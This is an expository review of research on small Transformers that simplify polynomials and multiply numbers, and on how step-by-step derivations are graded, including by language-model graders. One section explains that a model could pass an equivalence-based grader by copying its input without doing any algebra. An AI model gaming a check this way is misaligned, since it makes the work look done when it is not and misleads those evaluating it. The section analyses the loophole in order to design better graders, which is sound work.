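Song and colleagues also use measures looser than equality, which help to show what is wrong with a wrong answer. In their example, the correct product is 116x⁹y³ − 7x². The answer 113x⁹y³ − 7x² fails on equality but passes all the looser measures, while 14x⁹y³ + 7x² passes the measure based only on exponents. For the one-variable products of degree 7, nearly all the outputs had the right number of terms, although every output was wrong. These measures can't replace equality in a score, because a wrong coefficient makes a polynomial wrong.

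When Song and colleagues tested two general language models on the same problems, they reported only two scores, equality and match up to reordering. This seems sensible, since those models weren't trained on the dataset's order of terms. The two scores were identical in every test, so whenever a model got the value right, it also collected like terms.

### A model that copies its input

The most permissive standard has a serious flaw for simplification. All the lines of a simplification are equal, so a model can pass an equivalence check by copying its input. Under teacher forcing, a model that copies each reference line it receives gets 100% stepwise and full-proof accuracy without doing any algebra. It would also get 100% endpoint accuracy by returning the question as its answer.

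Recursive generation would expose this model, because the model would keep writing the starting polynomial and never reach a normal form. But the grader would still need a way to recognise a normal form, which an equivalence check doesn't provide.

The problem doesn't arise in the same way for integration, because a network that copied the integrand would almost always fail the derivative check. But in simplification, the given expression already equals the answer and differs from it only in form.

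Mathematicians who work on computer marking have long known about this. Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin (2009), in *A Comparison of Equality in Computer Algebra and Correctness in Mathematical Pedagogy*, asked how to prevent students from "regurgitating the question". In one of their examples, a student asked to differentiate sin²(2x) just writes d/dx sin²(2x). This is mathematically correct, but they would give it no marks. They would give 0.7 of a mark to 2 sin(2x) cos(2x), which is wrong by a factor of 2 but shows that the student knows how to differentiate.

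They suggest dividing the rules of algebra into three groups. A student loses no marks for failing to apply an "underlying" rule, such as ab = ba, and loses part of a mark for failing to apply a "venial" rule, such as 2 + 3 = 5. If the marking program has to apply a "fatal" rule to turn the student's answer into the correct one, the student hasn't answered the question. Which rules are fatal depends on what the exercise is about. Collecting like terms is venial in an exercise on differentiation, but it would have to be fatal in a facstep, where it is the whole task.

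A check of form also has to be precise. In a later paper with the same title, Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin (2010) point out that a student could "factor" x² − 1 as 1 × (x² − 1), which is formally a product. The normal form of a polynomial leaves less room for such tricks, since a program can easily check that an answer has no brackets, no two like terms and the right order. But a check of form can still pass a wrong answer. STACK's Expanded test compares a student's answer with the expansion of that same answer and, as STACK's documentation explains, ignores the teacher's answer, so 7x would pass for every question. A sound score for the final line therefore needs to check both its form and whether it equals the correct answer.

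Intermediate lines aren't in normal form, so a grader needs another way to tell whether the model has made progress. STACK can check students' working line by line, but its tests confirm only that all the lines are equivalent. According to STACK's *Equivalence input assessment*, they have no concept of "step size" and don't check whether a student has worked in a sensible order. A teacher who wants to see a particular line has to search for it separately. In the documentation's example, students simplify log₅(25) to 2, and the teacher wants to see log₅(5²) on the way. A student who skips that line passes the equivalence test but fails the search.

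For the polynomial task, a grader could count the work that remains: products to tidy, products to multiply out, and the final sum. The three-product example starts with one product to tidy, three to multiply out and one sum, for a count of five. Each COARSE step lowers the count by one, whereas copying the first line leaves it at five and jumping straight to the answer lowers it to zero. The grader could therefore require each line to equal the one before and lower the count by one. This check needs no reference sequence, and the falling count also proves that the derivation must end. A grader with a reference sequence can get similar protection more simply by using match up to reordering, which rejects copied lines but also rejects valid steps in another order.

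Agarwal and colleagues describe only a check that an output is equivalent to the reference line. Infinitely many outputs would pass it, including every line of a derivation that takes the steps in any other valid order. The check therefore doesn't depend on the unique step sequence that they designed their polynomials to have. Their statement that each input has only one correct output is true of the reference sequence, but not of the outputs that would pass the check.

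Their models are unlikely to have got high scores by copying, because training rewarded them only for producing the next reference line and gave them no reason to learn to copy. Smaller lapses are more plausible. A model would still have received full marks if it left x¹ instead of writing x, put the terms in the wrong order, or multiplied out a product too early. The scores are therefore good evidence that the models kept the value of the polynomial unchanged from line to line, but weaker evidence that they carried out the steps in the reference sequence.

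## What Transformers trained on polynomial simplification learned

Agarwal and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch, with no earlier training on mathematics or language. The default network has four layers that process the input and four that generate the output, and it represents each token as a list of 256 numbers. The step-by-step models stopped improving after training on between 2.3 and 6.3 million single steps.

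An earlier version of the paper was titled *Do Transformers Understand Polynomial Simplification?*. In *relevant ICLR 2021 submissions*, on a chat forum for users of the proof assistant Lean, Lacker (2020) answered roughly "no", judging that a Transformer trained to imitate an existing simplification algorithm doesn't quite manage it. This is close to the truth for larger problems but too harsh for problems like those in training, where many of the models got more than 90% of derivations completely right.

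### Accuracy with and without written steps

The table gives the results for COARSE steps and prefix notation, in percent. The endpoint figures are those of the answer-only networks.

| Setting | Endpoint, one variable | Full-proof, one variable | Stepwise, one variable | Endpoint, two variables | Full-proof, two variables | Stepwise, two variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMALL COEFF | 97.8 | 95.3 | 98.97 | 93.93 | 91.2 | 98.08 |
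| MEDIUM COEFF | 95.87 | 93.6 | 98.58 | 92.77 | 84.5 | 96.03 |
| LARGE COEFF | 85.87 | 83.5 | 96.25 | 86.6 | 83.7 | 96.23 |
| NO BACKTRACK | 78.87 | 79.7 | 95.38 | 79.2 | 63.2 | 89.87 |
| MEDIUM DEGREE | 94.33 | 87.7 | 96.82 | 83.73 | 83.4 | 96.41 |
| MEDIUM TERMS | 89.8 | 76.3 | 95.78 | 87.07 | 67.8 | 93.58 |

The answer-only networks did better in 11 of these 12 comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues also tried infix notation and FINER steps, bringing the total to 48 comparisons, and the answer-only networks did better in 45 of them. The largest gap was 26 percentage points, for MEDIUM TERMS with two variables and infix notation, where the answer-only network solved 90% of problems and the COARSE step-by-step model completed 64% of derivations.

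Long derivations explain much of that gap. The error counts imply that these MEDIUM TERMS derivations average about seven and a half steps, compared with about five in MEDIUM COEFF. The model must also copy the unchanged parts of the line at every step, whereas an answer-only network writes just one line.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the step-by-step models, though. In MEDIUM COEFF with one variable, the answer-only network trained on 6.1 million whole problems, while the step-by-step model trained on 5.3 million single steps, about the number in 1.1 million derivations. Even so, the answer-only results show that, at these sizes, a small Transformer can multiply out several products and add them up without writing intermediate steps.

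Agarwal and colleagues state in their poster that step-by-step solvers "could usually outperform" the end-to-end model, but the paper's tables contradict this for the basic models. The claim is true of LARGE COEFF and NO BACKTRACK if the step-by-step models also get a calculator or a special training schedule, but the end-to-end models had neither.

FINER steps rarely helped. They gave the best one-variable result in SMALL COEFF (98.9%, with infix notation), but they lowered full-proof accuracy in MEDIUM COEFF from 84.5% to 72.4% with two variables and prefix notation.

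The models' confidence was a good guide to whether a step was correct. By the measure described earlier, 82.83% of the one-variable MEDIUM COEFF model's steps counted as sure, and 99.88% of those were correct. No other basic model had a lower rate. The share of sure steps ranged from 93% in the easiest setting to 59% in NO BACKTRACK with two variables. A program could therefore accept the sure steps and pass the rest to SymPy. But Agarwal and colleagues report these figures only for the kind of problem each model was trained on, and a network may be just as confident when it is wrong about an unfamiliar kind.

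### Where the models went wrong

With one variable, more than 80% of errors in most settings occurred in mulsteps, which multiply out a product. In MEDIUM COEFF the figure was about 95%, although mulsteps make up only about half of the steps there. With two variables, a larger share of the errors occurred in the final addition, up to about a third in one MEDIUM DEGREE run, which makes sense because there are more kinds of terms to match up. Facsteps accounted for about a quarter of the errors in some MEDIUM TERMS runs, where factors can have four terms instead of three.

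When the model gets a mulstep wrong, it may have multiplied incorrectly or tried to multiply the wrong part of the expression. To distinguish these errors, Agarwal and colleagues added a marking step before every ordinary step. In the marking step, the model has to copy the line, put markers around the part to simplify next, and name the operation. For (5x² + xy)(3x)(2), with FINER steps, it has to mark (5x² + xy)(3x) and name multiplication as the next operation.

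The models learned where to work next and what to do there, and they rarely made mistakes in marking steps. In MEDIUM COEFF with one variable and COARSE steps, 158 of 1,000 derivations failed, but the first error was in a marking step in only seven. Marking steps make up half of an annotated derivation, so the model got only about 0.16% of them wrong, compared with about 3.3% of the other steps. In the worst setting, the error rate for marking was about 0.5%. Choosing the next step is easier than it may sound because the order of the steps is fixed.

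Marking also made the derivations worse overall, often by 7 to 10 points. Lack of practice at algebra is a likelier reason than the one Agarwal and colleagues suggest, which is that annotated derivations are twice as long. The annotated model trained on 3.5 million steps, half of which were marking steps, while the ordinary model trained on 4.3 million steps of algebra. The extra steps in the annotated derivations were almost always right, but in the MEDIUM COEFF example, the number of derivations that first failed at a mulstep rose from 69 to 134.

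To test the arithmetic by itself, Agarwal and colleagues trained networks to add and multiply four-digit and nine-digit numbers. Addition quickly reached 99% accuracy, but multiplication never got past 1%, even after 2 million examples. They conclude that multiplying numbers is a consistent bottleneck for Transformers.

The test shows less about the polynomial models than it seems to. In LARGE COEFF, a factor starts with coefficients of at most 10, so most of the multiplications are ones that schoolchildren memorize. A network could fail completely at products like 4,837 × 2,916 and still get 7 × 8 right. A mulstep also involves more than multiplying numbers. To expand (2x + 3)(4x + 5), the model must pair every term in one factor with every term in the other, add exponents, and combine 10x and 12x into 22x.

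### Adding a calculator

Agarwal and colleagues then gave the arithmetic to a calculator. To multiply (3x)(4x), the model writes [3*4]x² instead of 12x², and the calculator works out the part in square brackets. The table compares the best infix models with and without the calculator, for one variable. The last two columns, calculated from the reported percentages, give the number of derivations per 1,000 that first went wrong at a mulstep.

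| Setting | Full-proof accuracy without calculator | With calculator | First error at a mulstep, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARGE COEFF | 84.6 | 95.7 | 146 | 36 |
| NO BACKTRACK | 82.6 | 87.2 | 160 | 111 |
| MEDIUM DEGREE | 90.8 | 90.5 | 83 | 87 |
| MEDIUM TERMS | 79.5 | 89.5 | 165 | 78 |

In LARGE COEFF, the calculator removed three quarters of the failures at mulsteps, so most of them came from arithmetic. In NO BACKTRACK, where the numbers are largest, it removed less than a third. Products there can have up to 27 terms, so the model has much more to keep track of. Mulsteps still caused most of the remaining failures in all four settings.

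The calculator brings no gain in MEDIUM DEGREE. The coefficients there are no larger than in MEDIUM COEFF, but the exponents go up to 12. In the example format, the model still has to add the exponents itself. With prefix notation, however, the calculator raised accuracy in MEDIUM DEGREE from 82% to 90.5%.

The models compared differed in more than the calculator, because Agarwal and colleagues searched for the best network size, step size and other training choices separately for each version. In LARGE COEFF, for instance, the best infix model without a calculator used FINER steps, while the best one with a calculator used COARSE steps. The search by itself achieved little, raising the LARGE COEFF score from 83.5% to 84.6%, and in MEDIUM DEGREE the selected model did slightly worse than the untuned one.

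### Training on easier tasks first

The other remedy was a curriculum, which introduces harder problems only after the model has mastered easier ones. One version started with products of two factors and sums that need no multiplication. It then moved to products of three factors, SMALL COEFF problems and finally the target setting. An algorithm tracked the model's accuracy on each task and shifted the training examples towards tasks the model was ready to learn.

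With infix notation and COARSE steps, the best curriculum raised full-proof accuracy by about 1 percentage point in SMALL COEFF, 2.6 in MEDIUM COEFF, 9.5 in LARGE COEFF and 10.84 in NO BACKTRACK. The poster gives a gain of about 20% for NO BACKTRACK, but this seems to be the gain in single-step accuracy with beam search, which rose from about 73% to 94%, rather than in full-proof accuracy.

Some of the gains from the curriculum may come from more training. In LARGE COEFF, the curriculum models were trained on about twice as many examples as the ordinary ones. But in NO BACKTRACK with prefix notation, the best curriculum model scored 86.48% with slightly fewer examples than the ordinary model, which scored 79.7%. Both used the same network, so the ordinary model's errors can't all have come from a limit on what the network could represent.

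In MEDIUM TERMS, every curriculum lowered accuracy, from 72.7% to at most 59.54% with infix notation and from 76.3% to at most 49.02% with prefix. The preparatory tasks stop at three factors per product, whereas MEDIUM TERMS allows four, so they may have prepared the model for the wrong problems. Agarwal and colleagues suggest only that a more carefully designed curriculum might do better.

### Problems larger than those in training

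The transfer tests used problems from settings the models hadn't trained on. This table shows full-proof accuracy for one-variable problems with COARSE steps and prefix notation. A dash means no result was reported for that combination.

| Training setting | SMALL COEFF | MEDIUM COEFF | LARGE COEFF | MEDIUM DEGREE | MEDIUM TERMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMALL COEFF | 95.3 | 33.4 | 31.0 | – | – |
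| MEDIUM COEFF | 96.6 | 93.6 | 33.6 | 20.8 | 26.1 |
| LARGE COEFF | 95.8 | 94.4 | 83.5 | – | – |
| MEDIUM DEGREE | – | 94.8 | – | 87.7 | 25.5 |
| MEDIUM TERMS | – | 92.7 | – | 18.6 | 76.3 |

Models did well on problems smaller than those they were trained on and badly on larger ones. The MEDIUM COEFF model's score fell from 93.6% to 33.6% when the coefficients grew, to 20.8% when the degrees grew, and to 26.1% when there were more terms. These scores may overstate how well it handles larger problems, because the larger settings also produce some problems within the MEDIUM COEFF limits. The LARGE COEFF and MEDIUM DEGREE models scored slightly higher on MEDIUM COEFF problems than the MEDIUM COEFF model did.

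Models trained on two-variable polynomials could also simplify one-variable polynomials. The two-variable LARGE COEFF model scored 89.4% on one-variable problems, compared with 83.5% for the model trained on one-variable problems. Two-variable polynomials often contain factors with a single variable, so one-variable problems were hardly new to the two-variable model.

A network that can expand (2x + 3)(4x + 5) may fail to expand (9x + 10)(9x + 7) for several reasons, and only some of them concern algebra. The drops alone therefore don't show that the model never learned the rules of algebra, even though a person who can expand the first product can also expand the second.

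The model may have memorised its multiplications as a table. If it learned the products up to 8 × 8 but no method for larger numbers, it would get 9 × 10 wrong even when it expanded the brackets correctly. The errors may instead come from how the model reads and writes numbers. The final coefficients in MEDIUM COEFF never exceed 120. If every number is a separate token, the model has had no training on the token for 250 and can't be expected to write it. If each digit is a separate token, the model has been trained on all the digits, but perhaps not in that combination. Similarly, a MEDIUM COEFF model has never had to write x⁹ in a correct derivation.

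Neither explanation works well for MEDIUM TERMS, which has the same coefficient and degree limits as MEDIUM COEFF but differs in line length and in the number of factors and products. A Transformer must represent each token's position, and it may handle positions beyond the longest training line poorly. The three large drops could therefore have different causes.

A short period of retraining can help to tell them apart. Lee and colleagues trained a network to decompose a polynomial into an outer and an inner one, using a million examples whose outer coefficients lay between −5 and 5. When they tested it on outer coefficients from 6 to 10 and from −10 to −6, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 5.67%. After further training on only about 2% as many examples, accuracy was above 90%. The network needed so little new data that it had evidently kept something useful from the first round. The safer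 conclusion is that most of what it had learned didn't depend on the particular coefficients, though Lee and colleagues take the result as evidence of a general understanding of how polynomials are built. Measuring how much the network reused would also require training a new one on the small data set alone.

In the same experiment, some training polynomials had terms split up, for example −71a² written as −4a² − 67a². Networks that also trained on these needed only 70% as many new examples to adapt. The polynomial simplification dataset contains many unsimplified lines of this kind.

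Combining the transfer tests with the calculator would give more direct evidence of why the models fail. If the MEDIUM COEFF model could expand LARGE COEFF products correctly when it only had to write [9*10] for the calculator to evaluate, the failures would come from arithmetic. If it still failed, one could check whether it can copy the unfamiliar numbers. For MEDIUM TERMS, the test should lengthen the lines without adding factors or changing the coefficients.

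In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) designed a set of algebra problems and used SymPy to check every answer. They vary nine features one at a time and keep the others as low as possible. To test length, they use sums of more and more single-digit numbers, and to test number size, they use products of just two numbers with up to 15 digits each. In one case they also include a control problem with the same arithmetic result, to show whether a model that fails on 7 + 7 + … + 7 has trouble counting the sevens or working out the total. Agarwal and colleagues' settings separate the causes of failure less cleanly, because raising the coefficient limits also allows longer factors.

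### Learned multiplication since 2021

Later research has changed how the arithmetic result is interpreted. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer Transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it got less than 1% right, much like the 2021 networks, and a 12-layer network did no better.

The middle digits of the product are the hard ones to learn. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, but the fourth digit from the right depends on ten pairs of digits, because it includes everything carried over from the columns to its right. Bai and colleagues found that the network quickly learned the digits at both ends but never learned most of the middle ones.

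The same small network reached 100% accuracy when its training examples at first included written steps, such as the partial products 48 and 360 and the running total 408 for 12 × 34. Bai and colleagues removed a few more tokens of these steps in each round of training until only the question and answer remained. This took about 81,000 different examples, far fewer than the 2 million that Agarwal and colleagues used without success. Another version had no written steps but also had to predict the running total for each column from its internal state, and it reached 99% accuracy. So the network was always large enough to multiply, but ordinary training didn't lead it to a working method. The results also show that correct intermediate steps can be useful training data even for a model that will never write them.

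A simpler change can help almost as much. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer network to give only the answers to four-digit multiplications. With a space between the digits, three runs got 89%, 80% and 78% right. A single run without spaces got 1%, and the network reached 100% with written steps. They suggest that the space gives the network a place to work out the next digit without also having to represent the previous one. When they replaced the network's internal state at one space with the state from a problem with a different carry, the digit usually changed to match the new carry. The remaining errors were nearly always off by one.

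Written steps don't help if one of them is too large. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes very small networks that split a multiplication into partial products. For 983 × 43, the network correctly wrote 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9, but then gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. It scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication because the format required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step. FINER sumsteps avoid this problem by adding only two products at a time. Agarwal and colleagues may have seen little benefit from them because most of their polynomials have no more than three products to add.

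Extending a learned method to longer numbers remains harder than learning it. According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), earlier Transformers used special formats to handle numbers two to three times as long as those seen in training, with high but imperfect accuracy. The paper uses a different kind of model to get exact results on longer numbers.

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, went further with an ordinary Transformer by training it on its own answers. It first learned to multiply numbers of up to five digits with written steps. It then solved slightly longer problems, trained on its solutions, and repeated the process. Without a check on the solutions, mistakes built up, and after seven rounds it got only 13.7% of six-digit multiplications right. The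 researchers then trained five networks in parallel, kept only solutions on which at least four agreed, and threw out suspiciously short ones. With these filters, accuracy was close to perfect for nine-digit numbers after 31 rounds, and a faster schedule reached ten digits in 19 rounds.

The filters work without correct answers, but they can let through a mistake that several networks share. An equivalence check on polynomials could catch every such mistake that changes the value of a line. The polynomial task therefore suits this kind of training well, and the training might also narrow the gap between MEDIUM COEFF and the larger settings.

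Other designs generalize to much longer problems. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) uses state space models, which compress their input into a fixed-size memory, and gives them access to an external tool. The first number in each training multiplication had up to 20 digits, and the trained models multiplied correctly at every length tested, up to 1,000 digits. Transformers trained on the same step-by-step solutions usually generalized less well to longer numbers.

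In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) trained a network with only 321 parameters to multiply integers. The network works on a grid of binary digits and updates each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it was right on every test up to 4,096 bits, or more than 1,200 decimal digits per number. The grid already contains the product of every pair of bits, so the network only has to shift these products into columns, add them and carry.

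Wei also trained Transformers on the same grids. They learned to predict each individual step correctly, but their accuracy fell to 0% when they had to apply the steps repeatedly on larger grids. Perfect stepwise accuracy on small problems is thus little evidence that a model can complete whole derivations on larger ones, even when the rule for each step stays the same.

None of these studies repeats the polynomial experiments, so it is unclear how much a better number format or training method would improve the results. Both would probably help in LARGE COEFF, where most errors came from arithmetic, but would help less with errors in pairing terms or adding exponents.

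Small general language models, at least, also still make mistakes when they multiply without written steps or tools. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five open models, the largest with about 3 billion parameters, 16,991 multiplications of up to three digits by four. The models got between 25% and 61% right, and accuracy generally fell as the number of carries rose. For one model, the average wrong answer was only 1.1% away from the correct one, an error that would be harmless in an estimate but would make a derivation wrong.

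Testing models on a single attempt can also miss differences between them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each addition and multiplication problem, using numbers of up to ten digits. Models with similar first-attempt accuracy could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once.

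Bolton and colleagues point out that the language models in commercial products have become better at arithmetic and often use a tool for larger calculations. As in the calculator experiment of 2021, the tool multiplies whatever numbers it receives, so the model still has to choose the right ones and put the results in the right place.

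## Grading valid derivations that differ from the reference

Grading a general language model against a fixed reference sequence penalises valid steps that differ from the reference in order or size. Fair grading requires a checker that accepts any valid step instead of comparing each line with a stored one.

Designers of teaching software have long faced the same choice. *Software for Evaluating Relevance of Steps in Algebraic Transformations* (Prank, 2013) describes an earlier tutoring program for equations that marked a student wrong for dividing 2x = 11 − 3 by 2 before subtracting. Prank's department at the University of Tartu used a more permissive program for logic exercises. It checked that each line was well formed and equivalent to the one before, and that the student completed the task. In exercises on rewriting formulas into a normal form, many solutions took 50 to 70 steps or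 more, so Prank decided to add a program that checks whether each step is relevant to the task.

### What a step checker has to decide

A checker must first turn each written step into something it can test. This is easy for a bare polynomial but harder for a language model's answer, which mixes formulas with sentences. One solution is to make the model write in a fixed format. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) describes a checker for science problems that reads an operation, its inputs and its result from every step. It repeats the operation, compares the results to within one part in 100,000, and tests whether the units agree. A neural network has to judge whether the operation made sense, because a wrong formula can pass both tests. For example, calculating kinetic energy as mv² instead of ½mv² can still involve correct arithmetic and give an answer in joules.

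A strict format can also make a slip in notation look like a mistake in reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests language models on formal proofs in logic. Its checker tolerates small deviations from the notation and reports the first substantive error.

Checking a step also requires identifying which earlier lines it uses. In polynomial simplification, that is always the previous line, but a step in a derivation with several equations can combine any of them. If the step's sources aren't listed, ten earlier lines allow 1,023 possible combinations. Testing the step against all ten lines together is quicker but can accept invalid steps. If one line states that x = −6 and another that x = −5, no value of x satisfies both, and every further line follows trivially. The logic proofs of Arkoudas and Batzoglou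 avoid this because each step lists its sources, such as lemma 5, lemma 2 and premise 12, and has to follow from those alone. However, a sound step fails if its list is incomplete, which was by far the most common failure in the human-written derivations that Ansari and Liza checked.

Finally, the checker needs a limit on the size of a step. Without one, a "proof" could jump from the premises to the conclusion in a single step that cites everything. That step might be correct, but there may be no program that can confirm it. For proofs that rewrite an expression with given equations, Arkoudas and Batzoglou let a step apply several equations only if it applies each one once, to parts of the current expression that don't overlap. Under the same rule, a student could turn (2x + 3x)(y + 3y) into (5x)(4y) in one step, because the two brackets are separate. Going straight to 20xy would break the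 rule, because the multiplication uses the results of both additions.

Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *EngTrace*, avoid most of these decisions by looking only for intermediate results. Their engineering problems come from templates that also calculate every quantity in a reference solution. The grader searches a model's response for these quantities in any order and accepts values within 0.5%. A language model judges the quantities the search misses, which make up 11% to 24% of the total. This method tolerates reordered steps and steps of different sizes, but a valid solution that never needs one of the quantities gets no credit for it. The mechanical checks also miss faulty reasoning when the numbers are correct, and they flagged none of the 60 misstated rules that Gull and colleagues planted in solutions with correct answers.

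*PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level physics problems, scores steps without a reference because such problems often have several valid solutions. Each step of the model's derivation gets 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it has the right idea but contains a slip, and 0 if it is wrong or irrelevant, which no simple program can judge.

### When one equation follows from another

An equivalence check can compare two polynomials, but an equation is true for some values of x and false for others, so a checker has to test whether two equations have the same solutions. For example, 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 and 8x + 14 = 4x − 10 are both true only for x = −6, although neither side of the first is the same polynomial as either side of the second.

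*Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) presents a benchmark of equations of the form ax + b = cx + d, with integer coefficients from −10 to 10 and exactly one solution. It accepts a step as strictly equivalent if the step leaves the equation's solutions unchanged. Examples are adding the same term to both sides, moving a term across the equals sign, and multiplying or dividing both sides by a nonzero constant.

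Other steps keep every true solution but may add false ones. Mazdarani and Toxtli call these steps candidate-generating, and accept them only if the derivation later tests every candidate in the original equation and discards those that fail. Squaring both sides of 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, for instance, leads to

3x² + 19x + 6 = 0,

which has the solutions x = −6 and x = −1/3. At x = −1/3, the two sides of the original equation are 17/3 and −17/3, so this candidate is false. Squaring made it appear because the squares of 17/3 and −17/3 are equal. Multiplying both sides by x would add the false solution x = 0 instead. A derivation that squares and then rejects −1/3 is valid, while one that squares and never checks is not. The validity of the squaring step therefore depends on lines that come after it.

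A program that does exact arithmetic generates and labels the derivations, which Mazdarani and Toxtli call traces. This table shows four traces for the same equation.

| Line | Correct, standard | Correct, unusual | Incorrect | Tricky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 | 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 | 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 | 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 |
| 1 | 2x + 7 = −5 | 8x + 14 = 4x − 10 | 2x + 7 = −5 | 2x + 7 = −5 |
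| 2 | 2x = −12 | 4x = −24 | 2x = −10 | 2x = −10 |
| 3 | x = −6 | x = −6 | x = −5 | x = −6 |

The unusual trace unnecessarily doubles both sides, but every step is valid. The incorrect trace contains one arithmetic error and carries it through to a wrong answer. The tricky trace contains the same error but still ends with the right answer. Incorrect and tricky traces also come in unusual versions.

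Whether the last line of the tricky trace passes depends on which earlier line the checker compares it with. The line x = −6 passes when compared with the original equation but fails when compared with 2x = −10. The results are reversed for the last line of the incorrect trace, x = −5, which follows from 2x = −10. Mazdarani and Toxtli avoid this ambiguity by asking only for the first invalid line, which is line 2 in both traces.

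### Language models as graders

Mazdarani and Toxtli gave such traces to three open language models: GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning. For each trace, a model had to state whether the final answer was correct, whether every step was valid, and which line, if any, was the first invalid one. The test used 1,080 standard traces and 1,080 unusual ones, with equal numbers of correct, incorrect and tricky traces in each group.

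The models accepted between 92% and 98% of the valid standard traces but rejected 76%, 84% and 85% of the valid unusual ones. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that the models often treat the first unfamiliar step as an error.

The models' verdicts on invalid traces make the result look worse. GPT-OSS rejected 76% of the valid unusual traces and 72% of the invalid ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Qwen3 rejected valid unusual traces more often than invalid ones. When asked to locate the first error, the three models were right on 14% to 24% of unusual traces, below the 33% that a program would have scored by always answering "no error".

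Two innocent explanations can account for only part of this. The models may have rejected some traces because they use squaring or multiplication by an expression in x, which can add false solutions. But only about a third of the unusual traces use these operations, so even if GPT-OSS rejected all of those, it must also have rejected more than 60% of the rest. Some apparent rejections may also have been malformed replies, which Mazdarani and Toxtli counted as wrong. But Qwen3 correctly judged the final answer in 90% of the same valid traces, so most of its replies must have been readable.

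Mazdarani and Toxtli then tried to improve the graders by training them further on 27,000 labelled traces, two thirds of them unusual. In a second version, they trained the graders on 4,000 examples with explanations that a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, had rewritten. The table shows the percentage of steps in unusual traces that the graders judged correctly.

| Model | Training | Valid traces accepted | Incorrect traces rejected | Tricky traces rejected |
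|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | none | 24.4 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | labelled traces | 23.1 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | rewritten explanations | 94.7 | 79.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | none | 16.1 | 68.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | labelled traces | 57.5 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | rewritten explanations | 85.6 | 29.4 | 10.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | none | 14.7 | 91.4 | 84.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | labelled traces | 97.5 | 34.7 | 50.8 |
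| Phi-4-Reasoning | rewritten explanations | 93.6 | 96.9 | 99.7 |

Only Phi-4 with rewritten explanations became a good grader of all three types. In several other cases, training mainly made a model accept more traces, including bad ones. Training could also damage performance on standard traces. Qwen3 accepted 94% of the valid standard traces before training on labelled traces and 49% afterwards. Phi-4's success may not extend to other kinds of unusual step, because the training and test traces use the same six kinds. Mazdarani and Toxtli recommend testing on kinds that the model hasn't trained on.

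Majority voting had mixed effects too. Each model graded a trace seven times, and its most common answer to each question counted. For untrained GPT-OSS, voting lowered the share of correct verdicts on the steps of unusual traces from 54% to 31%. For Qwen3 trained on labelled traces, it raised accuracy in locating the first error from 45% to 82%. With voting, Phi-4 with the same training accepted every trace, right or wrong. Mazdarani and Toxtli explain that voting cancels random errors but strengthens systematic ones.

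The vote counting may also have contributed. On valid unusual traces, untrained GPT-OSS voted that there was no invalid line 96% of the time, but that every step was valid only 19% of the time. These answers contradict each other in most cases, and voting on complete replies might have given a different result.

Larger models make far fewer such mistakes, at least in logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had 24 models check 300 proofs, 53 of which contained a planted error. GPT-5.2 rejected only 12% of the 247 valid proofs, although DeepSeek-V3 rejected all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted none of the flawed proofs. The rejection rates on linear equations, which come from fairly small models, therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for the strongest ones. But the logic proofs all follow the same style, so they don't test how a strong model grades a proof that uses an unfamiliar method.

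A model may also give the correct verdict without checking the proof. On 200 proofs that rewrite expressions with given equations, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the correct verdict 99% of the time. Its score fell to 74% when it also had to identify, for each step of every valid proof, which part of the expression changed and which equation justified the change.

A grader given a reference solution can still penalise valid derivations that differ from it. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that a language model sometimes lowered a student's mark because the approach differed from the instructor's. The model also penalised skipped steps that the course allowed. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave language models a deliberately false solution as the reference. Their average marking error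 rose from between 0.04 and 0.12 to between 0.29 and 0.60, where 1 is the full mark. In many cases, a model gave almost no marks to a correct answer because it differed from the false one.

### Checkers that call SymPy

In recent work, a language model reads the derivation and decides what to test, and SymPy, a computer algebra library, does the calculation. *Adapting Mathematical Domain Reasoners* (2010) notes, in a discussion of teaching software, that computer algebra systems are well suited to confirming answers but less suited to suggesting a sensible next step or recognising a common misconception.

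Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, used such a checker to choose among 50 attempted solutions to each problem. A language model splits a solution into steps, writes a SymPy script for each calculation it can test, compares the output with the step, and then passes or fails the whole solution. It found an average of 8.2 steps per solution and wrote scripts for 83% of the steps. In one cosmology problem, recomputing an integral in SymPy showed that the solution's value for it was off by a factor of σ, the standard deviation, which had made the final result wrong.

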